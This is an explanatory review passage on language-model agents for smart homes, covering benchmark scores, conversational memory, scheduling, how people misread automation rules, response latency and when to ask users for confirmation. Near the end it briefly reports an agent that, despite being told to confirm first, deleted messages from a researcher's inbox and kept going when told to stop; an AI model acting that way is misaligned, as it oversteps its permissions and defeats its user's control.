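The more devices a home has, the more states an agent has to track. In *SMH-Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 12 percentage points lower in the largest home than in small homes when it received a full description of the home, and the drop was similar when it used tools (from 90.2% to 78.6%). The paper gives conflicting scores for the full-description setting. Its text reports 95.3% in small homes and 83.8% in the largest, while its detailed results report 88.9% and 76.8%. The detailed figures are probably right, because they fit the model's overall score of 83.5%. The higher pair would fit only if the model had scored about 64% in medium-sized homes, far below its score in the largest.

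The size of the home matters much more for some requests than for others. These are Gemini 3.1 Pro's detailed results with the full description:

| Type of request | Small homes | Largest home |
|---|---|---|
| Single commands | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Several devices | 94.4% | 66.0% |
| Standing rules | 77.3% | 56.7% |
| Questions about the home | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Remembered preferences | 76.0% | 100% |

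Picking one named lamp from a long list is apparently not much harder than picking it from a short one. A request such as "set all lights whose brightness is above 80% to 40%" gets harder as the list grows, because the agent has to check every light. If it handles each light correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets every light right 95% of the time with five lights but only 74% of the time with thirty.

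DeepSeek-V3.2 did far worse on requests for several devices. With tools, its score fell from 80.8% in small homes to 14.0% in the largest. This may be partly because it ran out of permitted tool calls, which happened in 75 tasks across the benchmark. The other three models whose errors the researchers counted never ran out.

All the tasks for the largest home size use the same home, and each category has only 20 to 50 tasks, so some of the differences may come from that particular home or from chance. The perfect score on remembered preferences is based on 20 tasks, and a larger home is unlikely to have made those tasks easier.

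### References to earlier turns

People also expect an assistant to remember what they just talked about. Suppose someone in the four-device home turns on the living room light, sets the heating to 19 °C and then says "turn it off". The thermostat is the most recent device, but it has no "off" command, so "it" must mean the light. An agent that picks the most recent device without first checking what it can do will get this wrong or give up.

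Trail keeps a list of the devices the user operated in the last three turns. When a request refers to an earlier device without naming it, the model chooses from that list or answers "none of these". Trail also has a small database of nicknames and preferred settings, each linked to a device in the registry. For "set the bedroom light to my usual, I'm reading", Trail chooses the light and the brightness command, then looks up the value stored for reading.

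To test this memory, Masood and colleagues joined HomeBench requests into 100 long conversations, one per home, with a median of 182 turns. They added 2,895 turns in which the user states a preference, names a fan "the tall fan", corrects a misunderstanding or refers to something as "it". For comparison, they used the fine-tuned model of the same size, with and without the whole conversation in its prompt.

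| System | Memory turns | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Trail without memory | 27.7% | 87.2% |
| Trail with memory | 75.6% | 87.0% |
| Fine-tuned model without history | 35.0% | 90.5% |
| Fine-tuned model with the whole conversation | 42.5% | 89.8% |

The scores without memory are well above zero because some of the added turns don't require memory. For example, if a user mentions a nickname they have never defined, the right response is to refuse. The improvement from adding memory is therefore more informative than the final score. The database added 48 points to Trail's score, whereas giving the fine-tuned model the whole conversation added less than 8.

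A structured record is easier to search than a transcript and easier to keep current. To find a user's usual brightness in a transcript, the model has to pick out one sentence from perhaps 150 turns about other things, while the same value can be looked up in a database by device and setting. If the user says that their usual brightness is 30%, later changes it to 50% and finally asks the assistant to forget it, all three statements remain in the prompt and the model has to work out which one applies, whereas the database no longer has an entry.

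A conversation transcript is an unreliable record of device states. The request "Turn on the balcony light" stays in the transcript after someone switches the light off at the wall, so an agent that relies on the transcript will act as if the light is still on.

But the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage. The fine-tuned model is small and was trained on separate requests, not long conversations. Large models are much better at using a long prompt. Masood and colleagues also designed the memory and the test, and the database has a place for each kind of fact the test asks about but no obvious place for "my parents are staying until Sunday", which a transcript would preserve. Each conversation had only one user, so the test doesn't show how the system would interpret "it" when two people in the same room both use the word.

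Agents also need a record of past device states to handle corrections. In one *SMH-Bench* task, the user has changed the direction of a bedroom fan and then says "Do not adjust the secondary bedroom; turn on the boy's-room fan." The agent has to turn on the second fan and restore the first one's original direction. The current device state includes only the new direction, so the agent needs to have saved the old one. Trail's correction feature repeats the command on the right device and stores the user's phrase for that device, but Masood and colleagues describe no step that restores the first device.

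### Scheduling an action

Some requests depend on a future state that the agent can only predict. Suppose the example home also has a kitchen with a light, a dishwasher and a washing machine. At 19:10 someone says, "turn off the kitchen light when the dishwasher finishes". The agent reads the dishwasher's countdown, which shows 2,820 seconds, or 47 minutes. It adds this to the current time and schedules the light to turn off at 19:57.

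SimuHome requires this calculation because its scheduling tool accepts only a clock time. Even if the agent calculates correctly, the scheduled time can turn out to be wrong. If someone pauses the dishwasher for ten minutes to add a plate, the light turns off at 19:57 while the machine runs until 20:07. A slow agent can also introduce an error. GPT-5.1 took 135 seconds on average over requests like this, so if it read the countdown at the start and the clock at the end, it would schedule the light about two minutes late. A rule that turns off the light when the dishwasher's status changes to finished avoids both problems, if the home's software supports such rules.

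Coordinating two machines takes another step. Suppose it is 19:00, the washing machine has 80 minutes left, and the user wants the dishwasher to finish at the same time. The dishwasher's programme takes 55 minutes, so

start time = 19:00 + 80 min − 55 min = 19:25.

This works only if the dishwasher's programme is no longer than the washing machine's remaining time. With a 95-minute programme, the dishwasher would finish at 20:35 even if it started immediately, and the agent should tell the user this. The agent also has to include every command the dishwasher will need at 19:25, such as switching it on before starting the programme.

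Seo and colleagues tested each kind of scheduling with 50 possible requests. The table shows the success rates of three models from 2025, with immediate commands for comparison.

| Type of request | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command, carried out now | 84% | 76% | 86% |
| At a stated time | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| When a device finishes | 46% | 60% | 72% |
| Two or more machines coordinated | 34% | 46% | 56% |

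The scoring requires precise timing. In one task, a dryer has to start 11 minutes after a dishwasher finishes. The simulator checks that the dryer is still stopped 99 minutes into the task and running at 100 minutes. Starting the dryer two minutes early would fail this check, even though the difference would matter to few households.

Bad timing explains only some of the failures. Seo and colleagues sorted all of GPT-4.1's failed requests by cause:

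| Cause | Stated time | When a device finishes | Coordinated machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing device command | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Incomplete or badly ordered plan | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong time | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Misread the home or the user's aim | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Timing was GPT-4.1's main problem only when it had to coordinate machines. For actions at a stated time, it usually got the time right but the device commands wrong. This is surprising because the model is good at operating devices immediately.

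The likely cause is missing feedback. In more than 40% of the successful immediate requests, the agent recovered after seeing an error message. But SimuHome's scheduling tool confirms only that it has stored the commands, and the agent receives no message if they fail later. If the 40% figure applies to GPT-4.1, at most 0.84 × 0.6, or about 50%, of its immediate requests succeeded without an error, which matches its success rate for actions at a stated time. The exact match may be a coincidence, because scheduled requests often contain more commands, but it suggests that the model was no worse at choosing commands for scheduled requests and failed more often because it couldn't correct its errors.

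Models differ more on requests with contradictory times. A user might ask for a light "in eight minutes from now, which will be 11:25 AM" when the time in eight minutes will not be 11:25. Every model had instructions to stop and point out such conflicts. GPT-4.1 did so in only 12% of cases and usually didn't notice the conflict, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 94% and GPT-5.1 in 100%. Both of the stronger models reason at length before they act. They did much worse when two machines could not meet the user's timing, for example because a washing machine could not finish before the guests arrived. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 50% of these cases and GPT-5.1 44%. To notice this problem, the agent has to look up how long each machine still needs and do the calculation, whereas it can notice a contradictory time just by checking the clock.

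### Writing standing rules

*SMH-Bench* covers rules that wait for a condition, such as turning off a light when a room has had no movement for fifteen minutes. In its 2026 results, these rules were still the weakest category for most of the leading models.

| Model | Full description of the home | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7% | 68.7% |
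| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 49.3% |

All three models scored lowest on standing rules when they used tools. Given a full description instead, two of them still did, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on ambiguous requests than on standing rules.

Tools help a lot with ambiguous requests, but they made GPT-5.4 considerably worse at writing rules. With tools, it produced no trigger in 44 tasks, compared with 26 when it had the full description. In one example from the paper, the user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever a sensor detected somebody. The agent inspected the sensors, asked about some that seemed to be missing, and stopped without creating a rule. A user who thought the question was a minor detail might assume the automation was already working.

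A rule can also be valid but have the wrong scope. *SMH-Bench* writes times in a code with seven fields, for the second, minute, hour, day, month, weekday and year. Suppose a plumber is coming on 14 December 2026, and the user asks the agent to unlock the front door at 8 that morning. The correct trigger is `0 0 8 14 12 ? 2026`. If the agent writes `0 0 8 * * ? *`, the door will unlock at 8 every morning. Both rules unlock the door on time for the plumber, so the household may not notice the mistake that day.

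### Rules that people misread

People also find automation rules difficult, so asking the user to approve a rule before it takes effect may not be a reliable safeguard. Researchers have studied this difficulty for more than a decade in work on *trigger-action programming*, in which users write rules of the form "if this happens, do that".

*Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) highlights the difference between events, which happen at a moment, and states, which last. For example, the temperature falling below 18 °C is an event, while the temperature being below 18 °C is a state. In two user studies, people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made mistakes when writing rules for a given behaviour.

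Suppose the living room in the example home is at 17 °C, and the user approves the rule "when the living room is below 18 °C, set the thermostat to 21". If the software treats the trigger as an event, the rule won't run until the room warms up and cools down again, because the temperature has already fallen below 18 °C. If the software treats it as a state and keeps applying the rule, the heating comes on immediately, and the software resets the thermostat to 21 °C whenever someone turns it down while the room is still below 18 °C.

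Huang and Cakmak also distinguish actions by how long they last. Locking a door is instantaneous, a dishwasher programme ends by itself, and a light stays on until something turns it off. Someone who approves "when there is movement on the balcony, turn on the light" may expect the light to go off when the movement stops, but the rule has no command to turn it off. Alexa+, a commercial product, had the same problem when it turned on the bathroom fan and never turned it off.

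Mistakes in a rule also make it harder to understand. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) describes ten kinds of bug and reports a study in which 153 people predicted what a series of rules would do. Half of the rules contained a bug. For most kinds of bug, people's predictions were less accurate when the bug was present. This weakens user approval as a safeguard, because users are most likely to misjudge the rules that most need correction.

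Suppose an agent writes 100 rules and gets 70 right, roughly the best score in *SMH-Bench*. If the user approves all the correct rules and spots half of the wrong ones, 85 rules take effect, and 15 of them (about 18%) are wrong.

Better wording could help a little. In *Language and Temporal Aspects*, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro asked 11 people without programming experience to express rules in different ways. "As soon as" clearly suggested a moment and "while" a period, but "if" and "when" were ambiguous. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study with 85 people, found that they tended to choose "when" for events, although it may be no better than "if" at helping people tell events from states. An agent should say "as soon as the living room falls below 18 °C" if that is what the rule means, even if the user said "when".

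Showing what a rule will do is probably more useful than rewording it. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) describes a tool that highlights possible problems and lets users run their rules step by step. In a study with 15 people, the tool helped them find and understand problems that existing platforms tend to hide. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues designed displays that compare two versions of a set of rules by their outcomes as well as their text. For the plumber's visit, an agent could list the next three times the door will unlock. If the list showed three consecutive mornings, someone who can't read the code would see the mistake.

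The preview also has to include existing rules. A summary of a 447-person survey in the US National Science Foundation's public archive gives the example of two rules with the same trigger, one of which locks a door while the other unlocks it. A user who approves the locking rule may believe that the door is locked when it isn't. More than 90% of participants managed to write a policy that would prevent unwanted behaviour in some scenarios, but nobody did in others. Participants didn't always object to patterns that checking tools flagged, so an agent that warned about every overlap would raise many false alarms.

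Another approach is to let users state what should always be true and leave the rules to software. AutoTap translates such statements into formal logic, then writes rules that satisfy them or repairs existing ones. In a user study, beginners made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote the rules themselves. In the example home, the user could approve "the front door is never unlocked between 22:00 and 7:00", and the software could reject any new rule that breaks it. This protects only against problems that somebody has thought to rule out. The software would still accept the faulty rule for the plumber's visit, because it unlocks the door at 8.

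## Responding quickly enough

Nobody minds if an agent takes a minute to write a rule for the plumber's visit, but someone who asks for light in a dark room won't wait that long.

### How long people will wait

People expect quick answers from each other. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* describes a study of yes-or-no questions in ten languages, where the average gap before the response was 0.21 seconds, ranging from 0.01 seconds in Japanese to 0.47 in Danish. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer study of 24 languages with an average gap of 0.06 seconds. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) points out that preparing to speak takes more than 0.6 seconds, so listeners must start planning their reply before the other person has finished. An assistant that starts work only when the user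 stops talking can't reply that quickly.

Interface designers allow longer delays, and Nielsen (2024) restates the limits they use in *Time Scales of UX*. A response within 0.1 seconds feels as if the user caused it directly, as with a wall switch. Within one second, people notice the delay but keep their train of thought. After about ten seconds, their attention drifts. An early review, Shneiderman's *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers*, found that frequent users generally prefer to wait less than a second. For exchanges that resemble conversation, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites an older analysis in which a pause of about four seconds breaks the flow of conversation. In a web-search experiment summarised in *Are we collaborative yet?* (2026), people noticed delays of more than one second but did not reliably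 notice those under half a second.

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people in virtual reality talk to nine characters powered by language models, such as a hotel receptionist, who replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Participants rated the characters as slower with each increase in delay. When the characters gave no sign that they were working on a reply, participants also found them less engaging and less competent at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5. When asked for their least favourite character, 33 of the 54 named one with the longest delay, compared with about 18 expected if speed had made no difference.

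Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above four seconds make the experience significantly worse. But they tested only three delays, so the threshold could just as well be three seconds or five. The participants were also chatting with characters and under no time pressure. Someone waiting for a lamp to turn on is probably less patient, because the wall switch is a few steps away.

### Where the time goes

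The table traces the command "dim the living room light to 40%" from the last spoken word to the reply. The times are invented but plausible for a model that already has the registry and device states in its prompt.

| Stage | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that the user has stopped talking | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Transcription | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Network delay | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Model writes the brightness command | 0.7 | 1.7 |
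| Tool call: the lamp receives the command and responds | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Model writes the reply | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Software starts speaking the reply | 0.3 | 2.9 |

The lamp dims after 1.9 seconds, and the user hears the reply a second later. Transcription, one model call and speech add up to 1.3 seconds here. Maslych and colleagues measured an average of 1.47 seconds for those three stages, with a small model on a powerful graphics card. Their participants pressed a button when they finished talking, so that figure leaves out the time needed to detect the end of speech. A home assistant has to detect it by listening for silence. A longer wait cuts off fewer people who pause mid-sentence, but it delays every command.

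Each extra tool call needs another model call to request it, so it adds 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 seconds. With n tool calls, the lamp changes after 1.0 + 0.9n seconds and the reply starts after 2.0 + 0.9n seconds. An agent that lists the devices in the room and reads the lamp's state before dimming it makes three calls, so the lamp dims after 3.7 seconds and the reply starts after 4.7. If the lamp rejects the command because it is off, the agent has to switch it on and try again. Those two extra calls delay the dimming by 1.8 seconds, to 5.5 seconds.

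Putting more information in the prompt saves tool calls, but a longer prompt takes longer to process. When Masood and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model the whole conversation, its median time rose from 0.49 to 0.73 seconds.

Software can also start speaking before the model has finished writing. Home Assistant reports that this cut the wait for its cloud voice from 6.6 seconds to 0.5, but the test was a request for a long story about a frog. Starting early saves little time on a reply as short as "the living room light is at 40%", and it doesn't make the lamp change sooner.

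### Measured times

| System | Time per request | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 in SimuHome | 36 to 135 s | Company servers |
| GPT-4.1 in SimuHome | 8 to 30 s | Company servers |
| AdaHome | 10.5 to 14.5 s | Home computer costing £200–300 |
| Sasha | 1.8 s | One graphics card |
| AdaHome | 1.3 s | The same graphics card |
| Trail | 0.17 s | The same graphics card |

The first three rows show the range of averages across types of request, and the last three show medians. The range for GPT-5.1 leaves out one type, in which the user asks for an action at a set time but gives contradictory times. Those requests took 13.5 seconds on average.

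Trail and GPT-4.1 were timed on different tasks, so the table doesn't show that Trail is a hundred times faster at the same job. In SimuHome, the agent must make a series of tool calls to find out what is in the home, and many requests involve hints or schedules. Trail starts with the registry and the device states, and Masood and colleagues timed only its choice of a command, not speech or a real device. The comparison also mixes an average with a median, and a few very slow requests can raise an average much more than a median.

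AdaHome's two rows suggest that response time depends heavily on hardware. Lim and colleagues ran AdaHome on a cheap computer, where direct commands took 10.5 seconds. Masood and colleagues rebuilt it on a graphics card and measured 1.3 seconds, though they also used a different model and different requests.

Comparisons within one study are more informative. When all three assistants ran the same small model on the cheap computer, Sasha took 15.1 seconds to handle direct commands, SAGE took 18.0, and Harmony, which reasons about every command, took 28.8. Even the fastest design on this computer exceeded Nielsen's ten-second limit.

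The slowest requests also matter, because they can take much longer than a typical one. On the graphics card, one Trail request in ten took 0.8 seconds or more, nearly five times the median. About a fifth of the test requests combined several commands, which probably explains most of the slow ones. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAGE took up to 151 seconds on a single instruction.

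A fast response can also be a sign of failure. In a study with 15 people, Yu and colleagues found that SAGE became faster as the tasks became harder. It ignored the condition in requests such as "When I watch TV, I want my house to be like a movie theater" and treated them as immediate commands. On the two harder tasks, it got every participant's request wrong.

### What reasoning costs

Models that reason at length take longer to act because they write many more tokens first. This table compares GPT-5.1, which reasons this way, with GPT-4.1, which does not, using results from Seo and colleagues.

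| Type of request | Gain in success rate | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | 2 points | 27 s |
| Explicit command, carried out now | 2 points | 56 s |
| Action at a stated time | 10 points | 95 s |
| Action when a device finishes | 26 points | 106 s |
| Two or more machines coordinated | 22 points | 83 s |

Each type has 50 tasks, so a difference of two points is a single task. On an explicit command, the user therefore waits almost a minute longer for practically no improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, did worse than GPT-4.1 on these commands and took nearly three times as long. The models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain all of the gain on scheduled actions.

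Reasoning helps most with the requests that can most easily wait. If the dishwasher has 47 minutes left, it hardly matters whether the agent takes 30 seconds or two minutes to schedule the kitchen light. But GPT-5.1 took 121 seconds on average to schedule an action at a stated time, so it would often miss the deadline for "turn off the light in two minutes". The user may also have left the room by the time the agent asks a question or reports a problem.

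People also judge a delay by what they would otherwise have to do, which for a single lamp is just flipping a switch. Setting up an automation takes more work. Yu and colleagues asked participants to do it with both Samsung's SmartThings app and the team's agent, IoTGPT. On the easy and medium tasks, IoTGPT without stored plans was not significantly faster than setting up the automation by hand, but participants reported that it took less effort.

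### Sending simple requests down a faster path

An assistant can avoid this conflict by using a slow model only when it needs one. Home Assistant first checks each request against templates and uses the model only if none match. The check takes almost no time, so it barely delays the harder requests. The template matcher and the model also share a history of recent commands. If the matcher handles "Add milk to my shopping list" and the user then says "Add rice", the model can add rice to the same list.

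AdaHome uses a language model as its *router*, the component that decides which path a request takes. The router labels each request as direct, indirect or ambiguous. Direct commands go to a simple prompt, and the rest go to one that asks for a short draft of reasoning. A router like this takes time itself. Let r be the time it needs, f the time on the fast path, s the time on the slow path, and p the share of requests that take the fast path. The average time is then r + pf + (1 − p)s, compared with s if every request takes the slow path, so routing saves time only when

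r < p(s − f).

In AdaHome's test, a third of the commands were direct, and the fast path saved about three to four seconds on each. The router therefore had to take less than about 1.3 seconds to save time overall, which seems unlikely on a computer that needed 10.5 seconds for the router and the fast path together. Lim and colleagues credit the routing for AdaHome's speed, but they compared AdaHome only with other designs, not with a version that had no router. If four in five of a household's requests were direct, the router could take up to about three seconds and still save time.

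Routing can also make an assistant more accurate, because reasoning sometimes leads small models to make mistakes. Harmony switched on devices nobody had asked for in 38% of the direct commands, and AdaHome never did.

The router correctly labelled only 68 of the 90 test commands (75.6%). When it mislabels a direct command, the user usually still gets the right result, but a few seconds late. Lim and colleagues conclude that routing errors affect speed more than correctness. But they switched off user feedback for this test, and AdaHome asks the user to approve its plan only if the router has labelled the request ambiguous. In a real home, an ambiguous request such as "movie night" would go ahead without the user's approval if the router mislabelled it.

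Even a perfect router makes response times uneven. "Turn on the kitchen light" might work almost at once, while "it's dark in the kitchen" takes four seconds. People would learn to wait two seconds if every command took that long, but when most commands work instantly, four seconds of silence looks like a failure.

### Reusing plans that worked

IoTGPT saves time by reusing its earlier work. When a user first says "make the bedroom ready for sleep", a language model splits the request into subtasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming the sleep light. It then writes the commands for each subtask, leaving blanks for values such as the temperature, and fills these in from the user's preferences. IoTGPT stores the subtasks and their commands, so if a later request, such as "keep the kitchen cool", also involves adjusting the air conditioner, it retrieves the stored commands and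 only has to fill in the values.

Yu and colleagues ran 97 tasks through IoTGPT, then repeated them in different words. Reusing stored plans cut the average time by 34% and raised the success rate. In the study with 15 people, having plans from those tasks in memory cut the time by 69% to 76%, though one participant said of the faster version, "it still feels long." One likely reason the user study showed a larger reduction is that its comparison started with an empty memory, while the first run of the 97 tasks could already reuse plans from earlier in that run. A household would probably save less time at first than either test showed, since the stored tasks closely resembled the test tasks.

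A stored plan can also be the wrong one. IoTGPT looks up stored plans by measuring how similar two texts are in meaning, and "lock the front door" is very similar to "unlock the front door". A developer would need to add another check to tell such opposites apart.

### Acknowledging a request before it is finished

When an answer will take a while, people signal to the listener that it is coming. *Wait for It* (2026), a paper on feedback from language model agents, explains that these signals are easy to produce and give the speaker time to plan. In the paper's virtual reality experiment, some characters used a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, one moment", while others showed a loading icon and played a sound.

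The gesture and phrase made the response seem faster at delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds, but did not significantly improve any other rating. The icon and sound had no significant effect, and two participants thought at first that the icon meant an error. A loudspeaker could use only the phrase, but the experiment always combined it with the gesture, so the benefit of the phrase alone is unknown. One participant did value the phrase because it showed that the character had heard, and someone waiting for a lamp to turn on needs the same confirmation.

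The agent's status messages have to match the information the software has at that point. The agent can accurately say "Setting the living room light" as soon as it has chosen the lamp, but it can't accurately say "done" until the lamp has changed.

### How delay causes mistakes

Suppose the living room light is off, a user says "toggle the light", and the agent takes six seconds to act. After four seconds, the user assumes the agent didn't hear and repeats the command.

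| Time | Event | Light if the agent sends "toggle" | Light if it sends "set to on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First request | off | off |
| 4 s | Second request | off | off |
| 6 s | First command arrives | on | on |
| 10 s | Second command arrives | off | on |

With "toggle", the two commands cancel out. The light comes on for four seconds and goes off again, although the agent has carried out both requests exactly as worded. "Set to on" is an *idempotent command*, meaning it has the same result whether the lamp receives it once or twice.

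Idempotent commands also protect against duplicates that the user didn't cause. If the lamp carries out a command but its response gets lost, the software may send the command again. Idempotent commands help too when the user gives up waiting and presses the wall switch at five seconds. A "toggle" that arrives at six seconds turns the light back off, while "set to on" leaves it on.

When someone says "turn on the light", the agent can send "set to on". Relative requests take more care. Suppose the light is at 40% and the user asks twice for "10% brighter", meaning ten percentage points. The agent can turn the first request into "set to 50", but if it reads the light again before handling the second, it will find 50% and set the light to 60%. Similarly, if the user asks twice to toggle a light that is off, and the agent reads the light after the first command has turned it on, it will send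 "set to off".

The agent therefore also has to recognise the second request as a repeat. A time limit alone is a crude test, since some people want the light two steps brighter. A better test is whether the first command had taken effect when the user spoke again. At four seconds the light had not changed, so the user was almost certainly repeating the request. If they had spoken at eight seconds, after seeing the light change, the agent should treat the second request as new. This test works for lamps but not for heating, because nobody can see a room start to warm up, so a prompt acknowledgement is the better protection there.

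Having fast and slow paths can also make commands run in the wrong order. Suppose someone says "make it cosy in here", which goes to the slow model, then changes their mind and says "turn off the light". The matcher turns off the light immediately, but ten seconds later the slow model finishes its plan and turns it back on. Making commands idempotent doesn't help, because the two requests conflict. The software has to record when the user made each request and drop any part of an older plan that would override a newer command for the same device.

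## Choosing which actions need the user's confirmation

Once an agent has decided what a request means, it can still prevent some wrong actions by asking for *confirmation*, the user's permission to send the command. Each confirmation further delays an already slow response, and people who hear too many of them stop paying attention.

### What a confirmation is worth

Let e be the chance that the command is wrong, n the chance that the user notices the mistake and stops it, H the harm a wrong command does, and c the cost of the prompt. The value of asking is

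e × n × H − c.

Suppose 2% of commands are wrong (e), each wrong command does 100 units of harm (H), and each confirmation prompt does 0.5 units of harm by interrupting the user (c). If users notice 90% of the mistakes when prompted, the average net benefit per prompt is 0.02 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.5 = 1.3 units. If they notice only 20%, it is −0.1 units, so the prompt does more harm than good. Prompts break even when the share of mistakes users notice is n = c/(e × H) = 0.5/2 = 25%.

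If one unit is ten seconds of the household's time, 100 units is about 17 minutes. The prompt then takes five seconds, like the questions about meaning in the earlier examples.

### Sorting actions by risk

A developer can use the formula to sort commands in five steps:

1. Take the whole command, including the room, the value and the time, and not just the type of device.
2. Estimate the harm if the command is wrong, counting rare but serious outcomes.
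3. Lower the estimate if somebody would notice quickly and could fully reverse the action. Raise it if the effect would last.
4. Estimate the chance of a mistake from tests on similar commands. Raise it if the recording was noisy, the device state is old or the value is unusual.
5. Ask only if the value of asking is positive.

The table applies this to five devices, with invented harms, a 2% error rate and a prompt cost of 0.5.

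| Command | Harm if wrong | Value if users notice 90% | Value if users notice 20% | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the living room light to 40% | 0.8 | −0.49 | −0.50 | Act |
| Set the thermostat to 22 °C | 5 | −0.41 | −0.48 | Act, then state the setting |
| Lock the front door | 30 | 0.04 | −0.38 | Announce, pause, act |
| Unlock the front door | 720 | 12.5 | 2.4 | Confirm, and check who is asking |
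| Open the garage door | 720 | 12.5 | 2.4 | Confirm, and check who is asking |
| Turn on the oven | 2,000 | 35.5 | 7.5 | Confirm |

The harms for the lamp and for unlocking a door are the eight seconds and two hours from the earlier examples. The oven's figure is an average. Most wrong starts only waste electricity, but if one in a thousand caused a fire and the household lost 5,600 hours as a result, the average harm would be about 2,000 units.

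Whether to ask for confirmation can depend on the command as well as the device. In this table, unlocking the front door by mistake is 24 times as bad as locking it by mistake. The risk of a thermostat command depends on the room and the temperature. *SafeAgent* (2025), which trains agents on simulated risks, includes a request to set the thermostat in a baby's room to 0 °C. Claude 3.5 and a Llama model without this training both selected that action. After training, the Llama model responded with questions about whether the thermostat was in the baby's room and whether 0 °C was safe.

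Uncertainty about what the user said can also change whether a command needs confirmation. If a noisy recording raises the chance of a wrong thermostat setting from 2% to 20%, asking an attentive user is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 5 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent should check the number it heard.

*A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) similarly ranks actions by risk, from ordinary queries through lighting and air conditioning to cameras and door locks, and requires stronger confirmation for the riskier ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, argues for considering whether an action can be reversed instead of treating all actions of one type as equally risky. Claude Code, a commercial programming agent, already does something similar in its automatic mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto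 mode*, it reads files and edits those in the current project without any check, partly because users can review the edits later. A second model must approve riskier actions, such as shell commands.

### What the platforms require

Amazon treats locking and unlocking differently. Alexa can't unlock a device until the user enables this for that lock in the Alexa app, but locking has no such condition, according to Amazon's documentation for lock makers, last changed in September 2026. The user also has to speak a code every time they unlock by voice, according to an Amazon announcement for the Japanese market. Alexa stores and checks the code, so the lock maker's software doesn't have to. The lock maker Schlage adds that the code has four digits and that three wrong attempts turn the feature off until the owner logs in to the app and re-enables it.

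Other security commands work similarly. Amazon requires users to turn on voice disarming for an alarm and then speak a code to disarm it. Opening the garage also requires a four-digit code, according to *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*, a help page from a home security company.

Google's *Secondary User Verification* lists the commands for which a device maker must ask for a PIN. They include unlocking, disarming an alarm, switching a camera on or off, and operating doors, garages, gates and windows. As written, the rule for garages covers closing as well as opening. Ovens are not on the list, so their makers can decide whether to require a PIN, although the oven has the largest harm in the table above. Google also requires a yes-or-no confirmation for temperature changes on air conditioners in Japan.

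A device maker can also decide case by case whether to ask for confirmation. In Google's example, the maker requires a PIN to open a door only when the owner's electronic key fob is not nearby. This spares the owner some prompts with little loss of security, because a nearby fob already shows that someone with a key is at the door.

Google's method also works if the agent doesn't ask for confirmation. When the assistant sends the unlock command, the lock maker's server rejects it with the error `challengeNeeded`. The assistant then asks the user for the PIN and resends the command with it, and the server checks the PIN before unlocking the door. Instructing the language model to ask first is a much weaker safeguard. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The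 agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to.

Home Assistant relies on users to choose which devices an assistant can control. According to Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist*, this keeps people from operating a lock or garage door by accident. Users can choose differently for each assistant, for example by giving Home Assistant's own assistant access to the front door lock but denying it to Alexa. This setting adds no work when the user gives a command, but it only controls whether an assistant can reach the lock and doesn't make it ask for confirmation before each use.

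Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* states that every device is "opt-in" and recommends exposing as few as possible, mainly for speed and cost. But in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, a Home Assistant forum post, Linwood reported finding one of two door locks already selected for the assistant, so owners should still check the list.

### Forms of confirmation

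The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Form | User's time | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit question | 5 s | Wrong device or value | A child or visitor who says yes |
| Stated intention with time to object | 1 s, plus a short delay | Wrong device or value, if the user is listening | Anything said to an empty room |
| Spoken code | 10 s | A speaker who doesn't know the code | A speaker who has overheard it |
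| Confirmation on a phone | 15 s | Wrong device or value, and anyone who can't unlock the phone | Approval out of habit |

A stated intention, such as "Locking the front door in three seconds", costs little because the user doesn't have to reply. It also catches fewer mistakes, since the agent treats silence as consent. Suppose it costs 0.1 units and users stop 40% of wrong commands, compared with 0.5 units and 90% for an explicit question. For locking the front door, where the harm is 30, the two forms are worth

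- stated intention: 0.02 × 0.4 × 30 − 0.1 = 0.14
- explicit question: 0.02 × 0.9 × 30 − 0.5 = 0.04

so the announcement is slightly better. The question becomes the better choice once its extra catches are worth more than its extra cost, which means 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.4) × H > 0.4, or H > 40. That includes the oven, the garage and unlocking the front door.

The pause has to allow for slow speech recognition. In the earlier timing example, the software produced no text until a second after the user stopped talking. If the user says "no" two and a half seconds into a three-second pause, the door will lock before the software has transcribed the objection. The agent should therefore stop the countdown as soon as it detects speech.

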